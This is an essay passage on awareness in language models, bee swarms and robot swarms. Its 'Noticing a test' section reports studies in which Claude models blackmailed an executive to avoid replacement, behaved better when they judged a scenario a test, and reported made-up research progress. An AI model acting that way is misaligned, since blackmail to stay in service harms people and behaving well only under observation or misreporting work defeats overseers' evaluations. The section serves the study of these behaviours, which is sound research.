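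At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

A model that misses 80% of injections may still have information about many of them. If its true false-alarm rate is 1%, the calculation used for the cautious observer in the blindsight example gives a sensitivity of about 1.5, so the model should be able to pick the injected trial from a pair about 85% of the time. Caution may well contribute to the misses, since some versions of the models that Anthropic had trained to refuse less raised many more false alarms. Models without any assistant training also raised many, with at least as many false alarms as correct reports.

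Lindsey checked some simpler explanations. The injection might have made the model say yes to everything, but it did not raise the number of yes answers to unrelated questions. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about bread. When he invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. The results did depend a good deal on the explanation in the prompt. When he only asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the injected concept.

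Other researchers have repeated the experiment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts, with the best results when the model answers as an assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open-source models could detect that something unusual had occurred but could not reliably name the injected concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In these models, reports that a thought is present depend on the injection, but reports of what it is about may be little more than guesses.

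*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a much smaller model that learned to report injected concepts, including some that were not used in training. The training may have created this ability, as with the robot that an engineer trains to press a key.

### The words a model is ready to say

Injection tests whether a model can report a state that an experimenter put into it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published in July by a team at Anthropic, describes a way to find the states that a model can report in general. For each layer and each token, the team calculated which direction of activity makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. Averaging largely removes a direction that leads to the word "eight" only in a sentence about spiders,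 and leaves directions that dispose the model to say a word whenever there is occasion to. The team called the combinations of a few such directions the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of effects used to calculate it. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active in the middle layers. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such replacements changed the answer as intended 70% of the time.

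The same information can matter for one task and not another. The next table shows what happened when the experimenters gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
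| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, which concerns a change, the experimenters replaced only the name of the language. The model's answer could still depend on another word in the J-space, such as "switch" or "foreign", so the result doesn't show that the model can report a change without using the J-space.

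A second experiment comes closer to blindsight. When a text has lines of roughly equal width, the model ends its own lines in about the right place, so it must have information about how many characters a line contains. While it was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the experimenters asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the replacement changed the answer from F to S. So the count controls line breaks by one route and becomes available by another when a question calls for it. A blindsight patient also answers when asked, but only by guessing, while this model answered nearly every question correctly.

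The experiments also show that probes can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues trained conventional probes to read the unspoken step in a question, then divided each probe into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only about 10 to 15% of the probe, but replacing it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Replacing the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the experimenters held the J-space contents fixed. Most of what these probes read therefore had little influence on the answer except through the J-space.

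### How much of a workspace it is

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the workspace of global workspace theory. They found some of the properties the theory describes but not others.

| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Many processes can use the same content | Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent. Across several topics, 76 of 192 such replacements worked, and 101 at double strength |
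| Little room | From a list of unrelated words, about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any one layer |
| Sudden entry | Given a blend of two countries' names, early layers represented the blend, but from about 38% of the way through, the activity settled on one country |
| Separate specialised modules | No clear evidence |
| Feedback loops that sustain the content | None while the model produces a single token |

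When the experimenters suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token through a wide band of layers, the model could still classify texts and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed nearly all the questions that needed a step it did not write down. It did much better on arithmetic problems when it could write out its working. Written words can serve as a kind of feedback loop, because the model reads them back in when it produces the next token. For anyone who accepts the unfolding argument, the lack of loops inside the model does not count against its being aware.

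Anthropic invited Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, to comment on the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call it a landmark but don't think it has fully demonstrated sudden entry. They suggest showing the model an image at gradually increasing contrast, to check whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. They also proposed a test of memory across a gap, which Anthropic adapted. The model sees word lists in which, for example, a list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made it harder for the model to complete lists with other words between the two, but not lists in which the two were adjacent.

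Anthropic was studying its own models, and Dehaene and Naccache have an interest in their theory's success. But outsiders can apply the method to open-source models.

The wide use of a single direction is the best evidence here of awareness in the functional sense. It doesn't show that the model can use information in ways that nobody fixed in advance, since its training text must have linked France with its capital many thousands of times. The question about the first letter of a character count is more convincing, because few texts can have contained anything like it. A stronger test would use a newly invented rule. For instance, an experimenter could tell the model that a country's "blick" is the third letter of its capital, then check whether replacing France with China changes the blick from R to I.

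### Noticing a test

Developers want to know whether models detect when they are being tested rather than used by an ordinary user, because a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them all. Three kinds of evidence bear on this question, and they differ in strength.

If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, that shows only that it responds to some difference between them. Testers may write longer or more alarming prompts than ordinary users do, and a model that refuses more requests in tests may be reacting to the wording. A fair comparison is also hard to make, because testers can seldom observe the dramatic situations they test in ordinary use.

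If a signal can be decoded from a model's internal activity, the model holds that information. In 2025 Jord Nguyen and colleagues reported that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3. But the probes might do this by detecting the typical layout of a test question, and their success doesn't show whether the model uses the difference.

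Models can also say that they are in a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked several models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This measures how well models recognise tests when asked, and they may not do so unprompted.

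A model's statement is more informative if the model also behaves differently when it makes that statement. In Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. But the statement may not have caused the difference, because the model may have been more likely to mention a test in runs where it was going to refuse anyway.

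Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a similar scenario and intervened on its recognition that the scenario was a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's J-space before it had written anything. They removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180, or 7%.

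This is much better evidence that the model registers the test and acts differently as a result. But it is evidence about the internal signal more than the statement, because removing the signal also changed the statement. An experimenter could test the statement separately by deleting "this is clearly a test" from the model's written reasoning, leaving its activity alone, and letting it continue. The 28 directions also represent fakes and experiments in general, so removing them may have disturbed more than the recognition of a test. And the model still refused in 93% of the runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

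The model sometimes does not report what it has registered. When an automated tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed one of its research teams, the J-space filled with words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The model's answer did not mention the search results or any suspicion of them, and it reported research progress that the model had made up. The experimenters read the J-space without altering it, so it is likely but unproven that its contents led the model to ignore the search results.

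A model can also register that it is being tested without registering a change from ordinary use to testing. Like the robot that overwrites its map, a model that keeps no record of earlier conversations has nothing to compare the present one with. Within a conversation, it can make the comparison because it can still read the earlier part.

### Copied reports and artificial states

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so they could produce convincing descriptions of inner states without consulting any. In "Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" (2025), Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan argue that a model was not introspecting when it described how it had written a poem, because its account imitated what human writers say. A clearer example comes from earlier work at Anthropic, in which a Claude model explained that it had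 added two numbers by carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. But inside the model, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people also give mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision.

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Their example is a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. As Lindsey notes, Song and colleagues object that anyone could make the same inference by reading the model's output, so the definition leaves out what is special about introspection. To exclude such cases, Lindsey requires the model to report a thought before mentioning the concept.

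Concept injection partly answers the objection that models copy their reports of thoughts from human text. That text is the same whether or not an experimenter injects "bread", so copying cannot explain why models report a thought on some trials with an injection and on none without one. Copying can explain the embellishments, such as a claim that the thought felt intense, and perhaps the guess that the thought was about an apple.

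Reports of experience need separate evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, Claude models described their own stream of consciousness in much flatter, more mechanical language. Their descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about anyone's experience, and the experiment does not show that the models' richer self-descriptions had reflected something they observed in themselves.

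The other main objection is that injected states are artificial. Models never encounter them in training, and Lindsey accepts that the experiments may therefore misrepresent what models do in ordinary use. The experiments could miss an ability that works only on natural states, or they could reveal a general mechanism for detecting unusual activity, one that has no function in ordinary use.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the direction for bread into their activity before that reply, they more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting it afterwards did not have this effect. So the models seem to check a word against what they had been about to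 say, which would help them notice when a user has written part of their reply. The effect was strongest in a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that models have several narrow abilities of this kind and no general view of their own activity.

The character count avoids most of the difficulty because the model itself produced that state while reading. The experimenters could observe the count entering the J-space when a question required it, and they needed to alter it artificially only to confirm that the answer depended on the count.

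## Honeybee and robot swarms that choose between sites

Researchers looking for a state in a language model at least know that it is somewhere in one program, but a group's information may be spread over many bodies. It took both of the warehouse robot's maps, Monday's and Tuesday's, to show whether the aisle had changed. If two robots keep one map each, neither has any information about the change, but the pair does.

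A group can have information that none of its members has. It is harder to say whether a group can be aware of something that none of its members is aware of, because awareness also depends on what uses the information. We have to choose a unit of attribution, the thing we describe as aware, which could be a component, a single robot or a whole swarm. Honeybees are a good test case because biologists can follow the individual bees and the swarm at the same time.

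### How a swarm finds a home

In late spring or early summer, a crowded colony divides. The queen and about half the workers leave the hive and hang in a cluster from a branch while some of them look for a new home, usually a hollow tree. A swarm may have 10,000 bees, but Rangel (2010) puts the share that serve as scouts at only about 5%. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described in American Scientist in 2006 how the scouts choose:

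1. They search separately. A good cavity holds more than 20 litres and has a small entrance several metres above the ground.
2. A scout that finds an acceptable cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, which indicates its direction and distance. Her first dance for an excellent site may have 100 circuits or more, and her first dance for a mediocre one about a dozen.
3. Other scouts follow the dance, fly to the site and inspect it. They dance for it only if they also find it good.
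4. Each scout keeps revisiting her site, but her dance gets about 15 circuits shorter each time until she stops.

The last step amplifies differences in quality. If one scout starts with 90 circuits and another with 30, the first performs 315 in all (90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15) and the second performs 45 (30 + 15), so a threefold difference becomes sevenfold.

Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, tested how well swarms choose. The bees were on an island off Maine with hardly any trees, so they had to consider the nest boxes the experimenters provided. Four boxes held 15 litres and one held 40 litres. The scouts never found the largest box first, but the swarms chose it in four of five trials.

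If each scout simply dances according to how good her own box is, the best box will gain scouts fastest. Some scouts visit several sites, but the process doesn't depend on their comparing them. Being aware of a change requires a comparison, and being aware that one box is better than the others presumably does too. Here the result of the comparison is the number of scouts at each box, which is not a state of any single bee. The fact that the big box is the best of the five is therefore a promising example of something that a swarm registers and no single bee does.

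### Breaking a tie

Dancing alone might never settle a choice between two equally good sites. Seeley and five co-authors (2011) gave each of two swarms a pair of identical boxes, and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. Scouts sometimes butted a dancer with their heads and gave a brief vibration, called a stop signal. The dancer usually carried on at first, but became more likely to stop as the signals accumulated. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own.

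The researchers used equations to work out what this does to the swarm. In simplified form, if A and B are the shares of scouts committed to each site, and s is the strength of stop signalling:

change in A = discoveries + recruits − scouts that give up − s × A × B

The equation for B has the same last term. If A is 30%, B is 20% and s is 1, each side loses 6% of all scouts to stop signals per unit of time, which is 20% of A's supporters but 30% of B's. The smaller side shrinks faster in proportion, so a lead that arose by chance can grow. If s is too low, the other terms cancel the lead and the swarm remains at equal support for both sites. The swarm settles on one of them at random when s is above a critical value.

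### How a scout detects a decision

Once the scouts have chosen a site, thousands of bees that have never seen it must warm their flight muscles to about 35°C so the whole swarm can leave together. Scouts prompt them to warm up by piping, which means pressing against another bee and vibrating their own wing muscles. The scouts need some way to detect when to start piping.

In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) considered whether scouts detect a consensus, when all the dances are for one site, or a quorum, when enough scouts have gathered at one site. In the four swarms they watched, piping consistently began after 10 to 15 or more bees had gathered at one of the boxes. In one swarm, it began twice while the dancers were almost evenly divided, so a consensus was not necessary. A consensus was not sufficient either, because in another swarm nearly all the dances were for the same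 box throughout, but piping began only when about 20 bees were there, stopped twice when the number fell to about 10, and resumed when the number rose again.

A later experiment, also described in the *American Scientist* article, changed the number of bees at each box. The experimenters placed five identical boxes close together so that the scouts visiting that location would spread out among them. The swarms took off an average of 442 minutes after discovering the site, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box, and all four swarms were slower with five. A lack of interest apparently did not cause the delay. *Quorum Sensing During Nest-Site Selection by Honeybee Swarms*, a student presentation on the experiment (Scheiner and Polonus, 2023), reports that the five boxes together had more scouts than the single box and that the rate of dancing did not differ.

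The quorum gives a single bee access to a fact about the whole swarm. A scout can't observe that 150 others support her site, because at any moment most of them are back at the cluster. But if each spends about a tenth of her time at the site, about 15 will be there at once, and she may be able to detect that by sight or by how often she bumps into them, though researchers did not know which cue the bees used. She doesn't need to count all the site's supporters or have any state that represents the swarm.

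This signal can mislead her. If 150 supporters spread themselves over five boxes, she will find about 3 at hers, even though the location has as much support as before. As with the bacteria that swim by magnetism, whether the signal is wrong depends on its job. It is wrong if it is meant to indicate support for a location, but right if it is meant to indicate support for one particular cavity.

Scouts can also reach a quorum at two sites at once. One swarm that Seeley and Visscher watched took off while many scouts were still at both boxes. The cloud of bees split, only about ten bees reached either box, and the swarm had to settle again. It moved successfully about an hour later.

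Engineers face the same problem with robots that can sense only what is near them. The University of Sheffield's Swarm Awareness project aimed to let a swarm measure facts about itself, such as how many robots it has, what share support an option, and whether it has reached a decision. The researchers call this "swarm awareness" because the measurements concern the whole swarm and no central computer makes them. They describe quorum sensing as a "meta-decision" about whether the swarm has reached a decision.

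Swarm awareness in this sense resembles metacognition more than awareness of the surroundings. A swarm could correctly detect that it had reached a decision even if the site it chose no longer existed. The term also leaves open whether the swarm or its individual robots are aware, since individual robots do the detecting.

### Robots that kept an outdated choice

Bees usually choose a home once, but a robot swarm monitoring a forest fire would have to keep revising its choice of the most urgent site. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with 50 Kilobots, which are small, very simple robots. An overhead system simulated sites of different quality, and a robot near a site could estimate its quality with some error.

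Each robot remembers one site and its estimated quality. It wanders and broadcasts the site's location, more often if the quality is high. It also reads one message at random from those it receives. If the message is about a different site, the robot drops its own choice, then adopts the site in a later message and goes to inspect it. Robots also find sites for themselves. Under one rule, called "compare", a robot that finds a better site than its own may switch to it.

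In the main test, all the robots began by favouring a blue site with a quality of 0.6. A red site with a quality of 0.8 then appeared. A run counted as a success if, on average, more than 80% of the robots favoured red over the last ten minutes. The swarm succeeded in all six runs when robots could communicate only with near neighbours, but failed to adapt reliably when every robot could communicate with every other. In simulations of a similar change, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never switched.

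To see why in a simplified case, suppose one robot has found red, and in each round each robot sends its message with a probability equal to its site's quality.

- With a single neighbour in range, the red robot sends a message and the blue robot doesn't in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of rounds. Only the blue robot sends one in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The blue robot is therefore much more likely to be the only one that drops its choice.
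- With all 49 blue robots in range, the red robot receives about 29 messages, all for blue, and is practically certain to drop red. Each blue robot has less than a 3% chance of reading the message about red, so only one or two of them drop blue. By the next round, nobody is broadcasting red, and all the undecided robots return to blue.

Reducing the range helps only up to a point. If the robots rarely meet, news of the red site spreads very slowly, and in the simulations swarms adapted fastest at an intermediate range. Talamali and colleagues also found that a fully connected network is best when the robots only have to spread information, not vote on it. A robot with perfect sensors may do well without communicating.

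In the fully connected swarm, some robots had information that a better site existed, but the group kept its old choice. This is the reverse of the bees' choice of the big box, since members registered something that the group did not. People with blindsight also have information that doesn't reach the processes that would make full use of it. The result also complicates the idea that awareness is global availability. The robot that found red could reach every other robot at once, but all the others could too, and their messages drowned out its own. A global workspace is supposed to prevent this by selecting the most important item before broadcasting it.

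Even the swarm that adapted did not register that the best site had changed. Each robot overwrites its old choice with the new one, so after the switch no robot has a record that blue was ever the best site. The swarm as a whole has no record either, because 50 robots that favour red are in the same state whether or not they used to favour blue.

The experimenters also tried a rule called "resample", under which a robot that comes across another site usually ignores it but has a small fixed probability of considering it. If the robot considers the new site, it is more likely to adopt it the better that site is. The robot doesn't use the quality of its old site, so no robot compares two sites. The swarm still moved to the better site, though more slowly than under the first rule. It did so because robots that found the better site adopted it more readily and then broadcast it more often. As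 with the bees, the only comparison was in how quickly support for each site grew.

### When a state belongs to the group

A bee swarm works somewhat like a brain, which is one reason to credit it with awareness. *Swarm cognition in honey bees* (Passino, Seeley and Visscher, 2008) lists similarities that include connected subunits, parallel processing and memory spread over different places. These similarities weaken the objection that a swarm can't be aware because it consists of separate bodies. But a brain also has all these features when it processes a face that its owner doesn't notice, so they can't be what distinguishes awareness from unconscious processing.

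In 2005, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposed a more specific condition, describing a decentralised system as self-aware if it contains information about its own global state and that information feeds back to control the system's parts adaptively. The bees' quorum meets this condition because the number of scouts at a site varies with the swarm's support for it, and a high enough number leads thousands of other bees to warm up for flight. The five-box experiment supports this causal link, because spreading the scouts out delayed takeoff.

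Individuals in a swarm need not have any information about what they are responding to. Foraging bees also use stop signals. *Hive Minded*, a study of how colonies respond to changes in food quality, found that these signals probably came from bees that did not know about the change.

Mitchell's condition may still be too easy to meet. The density of cars in a traffic jam is a global state, and drivers who see brake lights ahead slow down and avoid a crash. We could say that the jam contains information about its density and adaptively controls the cars, but hardly anyone would call it aware.

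The philosopher Bryce Huebner set stricter limits in his book *Macrocognition* (2014). He warned against ascribing mental states to a group if its behaviour merely results from simple rules its members follow, or if the group can do nothing more sophisticated than its members can. The traffic jam fails both tests. A bee swarm does better on the second, because it can choose the best of five boxes even if each scout has seen only one. But the scouts' rules are fairly simple, so applying the first test strictly excludes the swarm too.

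Another approach is to ask whether the group is an agent. In a 2018 paper on group consciousness, the philosopher Christian List discussed corporations, courts and states, which can represent the world, have goals and act on them. List and Philip Pettit had argued earlier that the judgments of such groups can differ from those of their members. For example, three robots might have to decide whether to call a forklift driver. They should call one only if the aisle is closed, the order is due today and there is no other route.

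| | Aisle closed? | Due today? | No other route? | Call the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Robot 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Robot 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority on each condition | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the fleet decides each condition by majority vote, it calls the driver even though every robot's own answer is no.

However, something has to count the votes. If a computer in the dispatch office does it, we could say that the computer reached the conclusion and the fleet only supplied the data. If every robot counts the votes, every robot will have the conclusion, and it will no longer belong to the group alone. The bees' quorum raises the same difficulty, because the scouts can act on the swarm's support only once some of them detect a sign of it. The comparison between boxes is a better example of a state that only the group has, because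 it affects what the bees do through the number of scouts at each box, and no bee has to detect which box is best.

But that comparison has very few uses. It determines where the swarm goes, and we have no reason to think the bees could use it for anything natural selection had not prepared them for. A route planner given the same comparison could use it to choose a backup home. So if awareness requires information to be available for new uses, the swarm is more like the newly hatched cuckoo than like the driver who notices her fuel light.

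### Measuring how integrated a group is

Tononi's integrated information theory offers a number, Φ, in place of these conditions. In 2018 David Engel and Thomas Malone used a practical version of Φ on groups of people and computers. The basic idea of such measures is to ask how much a group's past state tells us about its present state, and then subtract what each part's past tells us about its own present:

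integration = information from the whole − sum of the information from the parts

For two robots, each with a lamp that is on half the time, the results might be:

| How the lamps behave | Whole | Sum of parts | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot copies the other's last state | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each robot repeats its own last state | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Each repeats its own last state, and the two lamps always match | 1 bit | 2 bits | −1 bit |

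In the first row, we can predict either lamp only if we know what the other robot was doing. In the second, treating the robots as a pair doesn't improve our predictions. With more than two robots, a researcher must find the division into parts that leaves the least integration, because a group that consists of two independent teams is not one integrated system.

Engel and Malone found that four-person teams with higher scores did better on a wide range of tasks, and that groups of Wikipedia editors with higher scores produced better articles. They also found that the score for internet communication rose over six years. They presented the measure as a way to study how groups interact. These results would be just as useful if no group were aware of anything.

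The practical measures have several weaknesses. Because the two lamps agree, the last row of the table gives a negative amount of integration, which makes no sense. A swarm could therefore get a low score just when it has reached a consensus and acts most like a single agent. The score can also be too high. If a dispatcher signals two robots and one reacts a second later, the faster robot's past will help to predict the slower one's present, even though neither affects the other. The result also depends on what the researcher records, such as messages or movements, and how often. Fifty robots can be divided into two groups in about 560 trillion ways, which is too many to check.

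Better measurements would not settle the functional question either. The loop and the chain that tracked the fire door had different values of Φ but produced the same answers. Conversely, two swarms might be equally integrated even if one chose good nest sites and the other wandered in an elaborate pattern. Tononi intended Φ as a measure of felt experience, and List drew on Tononi's theory to argue, tentatively, that groups such as corporations lack such experience.

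### Individual rules and the choice of observer

A sceptic might say that the rules each bee follows explain everything the swarm does, so we don't need to mention the swarm's states. The work on stop signals seems to support this, because Seeley and his co-authors derived their equations for the swarm entirely from what individual scouts do.

But explaining the whole in terms of its parts doesn't show that it has no states of its own. We could in principle explain the forklift driver's decision to go round by the loading bay in terms of neurons, and he would still be aware of the pallet. The rules also don't make the group's behaviour obvious. Talamali and colleagues found that a swarm with a good site would leave it only for a much better one, while a swarm with a poor site would move for a small improvement, although no robot had a rule to that effect. To predict whether a swarm will move,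 we need facts about the group, namely how many robots support each site and how densely the robots are packed.

This reply only partly succeeds. It shows that the group's states are real and useful for prediction, but so is the density of a traffic jam. The sceptic can accept this and still deny that the group's states amount to awareness.

Another objection is that there may be no fact about whether something is a swarm. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compare a flock of starlings, a drone show that forms the image of a bird, and 75,000 rubber ducks floating down the Chicago River in a charity race. Most people call the starlings a swarm but not the ducks, and they disagree about the drones. Engineers tend to focus on the drones' successful coordination, and biologists on how it came about. Vega and Nowzari conclude that "swarm" and "emergence", the appearance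 of new properties at the level of the group, depend on what an observer perceives and already knows. If they are right, whether a swarm is aware might seem to depend on the observer too.

Some of the researchers Vega and Nowzari discuss reply that a group's properties exist regardless of what anyone knows about them. Vega and Nowzari's own example of six machines moving round a circle at equal distances suggests how to test this. From the machines' paths alone, an observer can't tell whether each one is following the machine in front or a fixed route of its own. The observer can find out by holding one machine still. If the machines behind it stop, the machines affect one another. If they carry on along their routes, they don't. Two observers would get the same result even if they used the word "swarm" differently.

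The choice of unit still depends partly on the question. The stop signals a particular bee received can explain why she stopped dancing. Explaining why the swarm left for the big box requires knowing how many scouts each box attracted, because no bee's visit to her own box explains why the swarm didn't choose the others.

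## A warehouse robot swarm given different degrees of awareness

Unlike biologists observing a swarm of bees, engineers can decide in advance what each robot in a swarm will be able to find out. *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems* (Lee, Meertens and colleagues, 2025) compares how efficiently a swarm of robots moved boxes around a warehouse when given more or less information. All four researchers worked on EMERGE, the European project on awareness in groups of very simple machines, and presented the experiment in July 2025.

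Their approach has five steps. With invented details for a warehouse, they might be:

1. Choose a dimension of awareness, such as awareness of space.
2. Choose a capacity that belongs to it, such as locating a box.
3. Build a mechanism that gives the robots this capacity, such as messages from robots that have passed the box.
4. Set a task, such as carrying boxes to the loading bay.
5. Choose a measure of performance, such as the number of boxes delivered per hour.

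The experiment had two levels of spatial information and two levels of information about the robots' bodies. The robots could learn either which quarter of the floor a box was in or exactly where it was. At the lower level of information about their bodies, the swarm could detect that a robot had a fault, and at the higher level it could diagnose the fault.

Suppose the floor measures 10 metres by 10 metres, an exact location is accurate to 10 cm, and a robot either works properly or has one of seven faults. There are then 10,000 possible locations and eight possible conditions. To compare the levels, the table shows how many bits a robot would need to send for each combination.

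| Location of the box | Condition of a robot | Digits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the floor | Faulty or not | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Quarter of the floor | Which fault | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Exact location | Faulty or not | 14 + 1 = 15 |
| Exact location | Which fault | 14 + 3 = 17 |

The swarm with the most information of both kinds was not the most efficient. Meertens and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be better for a system to be "just aware enough" for its job.

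The result is surprising at first, because a swarm that made the best use of its information could ignore anything it didn't need. So either handling the extra information hindered the robots or they used it badly. Handling it might get in the way if, for example, the robots' radios sent 16 digits at a time. Any of the first three combinations would fit into one message, but the richest would need two. The robots might also use exact locations badly. If ten of them learn where a box is, all ten may set off for it, and nine of the journeys are wasted. Robots that know only which quarter of the floor it is in have to spread out and search, and may find other boxes on the way. Similarly, the Kilobots adapted better when each could communicate only with its near neighbours.

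Both explanations fit the result, but they suggest different remedies. The robots need less information if their messages are too long, but more if they are crowding round the same box, because they then need to know which boxes the others are already fetching. The result also depends on what we measure. A diagnosis might slow the swarm down today but save a technician an hour tomorrow, and a count of boxes per hour would not include that saving.

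### Robots that work out their positions together

A robot can use a box's exact location only if it also knows its own location. A ceiling camera could provide this, but then the swarm would depend on a central system. *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms* (Jones and Hauert, 2024) describes how robots that sense and communicate only locally can build a shared frame of reference.

They use a method called Gaussian belief propagation. Each robot's estimate of its position is a bell curve, which has a most likely value and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The robots improve their estimates by observing their neighbours and exchanging messages. In a single aisle, one exchange might go as follows:

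1. Robot A estimates that it is 2.0 metres along the aisle, with a variance of 0.04.
2. It measures robot B as 3.0 metres ahead, with a variance of 0.05.
3. It therefore tells B that B is at 5.0 metres, with a variance of 0.09, since the variances of independent errors add up.
4. B had estimated from the turning of its own wheels that it was at 5.6 metres, with a variance of 0.18. It combines the two estimates, and gives more weight to the less uncertain one.

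new position = (5.0/0.09 + 5.6/0.18) / (1/0.09 + 1/0.18) = 5.2 metres

new variance = 1 / (1/0.09 + 1/0.18) = 0.06

B's typical error falls from about 42 cm to about 24 cm. B can then help robot C, which may be too far away for A to observe. Because the robots keep moving, they meet new neighbours and make new measurements, and the whole swarm gradually settles on one frame of reference. No robot collects all the measurements. Jones and Hauert report that the method needs little bandwidth or computing power. They studied its performance in simulation and applied it to arranging robots in simple shapes and moving goods in a warehouse.

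The method has to avoid counting evidence twice. When B replies to A, it leaves out what A told it, because otherwise A would treat its own estimate as independent confirmation. But A's estimate can still return to it through B and then C. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the estimated positions are still correct if the messages stop changing, but the robots usually become too confident in them. A robot could therefore have good information about its position but not about how reliable that information is.

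The robots' positions are also relative to the swarm. If someone moved all the robots ten metres east while they were switched off, their measurements of each other would not change. At least one robot would have to recognise something fixed, such as a shelf, for the swarm to locate itself in the building.

### Robots that detect each other's faults

A robot with a dead battery can't report that it has stopped, so it helps if other robots can notice. In a doctoral thesis, Millard proposed that each robot simulate its neighbours in an internal copy of the world, compare the predictions with what the neighbours actually do, and treat any significant difference as a fault.

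Suppose the simulation predicts that a neighbour will travel 1.0 metre in the next ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 10 cm for healthy robots. A neighbour that travels only 0.6 metres is four standard deviations short, so it probably has a fault. If an observer reports a fault whenever the distance is more than three standard deviations from the prediction, it wrongly flags a healthy robot in about 0.27% of checks. If 20 robots each have three observers that check them every ten seconds, the swarm makes 360 checks and raises about one false alarm per minute.

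The swarm could require at least two of the three observers to agree. If their errors were independent, a false alarm would then occur only about every six hours. But the errors may not be independent. If a robot slows on spilled oil that is missing from all three observers' simulations, they will all wrongly agree that it is faulty.

To diagnose a slow neighbour, an observer could run several simulations of it, one with a weak left wheel, one with a weak right wheel and one with a blocked sensor, and pick the one that matches best. The four-legged robot compared candidate models of its own body in a similar way. Diagnosis takes more computing than detection, and the observer may have to watch for longer before the simulations make different predictions, so it could well reduce a swarm's efficiency.

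Most work on faults in swarms has dealt with sudden failures. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, points out that many faults develop gradually and argues that swarms should deal with them before they do harm. Gradual faults are also a good test of whether a swarm registers change. A robot that becomes 1% slower every day loses 26% of its speed in 30 days. But if its neighbours adjust their simulations of it every evening to match what they saw, they will never find a difference of more than about 1%. To detect the decline, they have to keep an old simulation and compare the robot with that.

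Lee and colleagues classed fault detection as bodily awareness. When robots detect faults in their neighbours, this description fits the swarm better than it fits any single robot. A robot that detects its neighbour's jammed wheel has detected something about its surroundings, and the robot with the jammed wheel may have detected nothing. The swarm has detected something about its own body only if we treat all the robots as one system.

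### Awareness that several machines share

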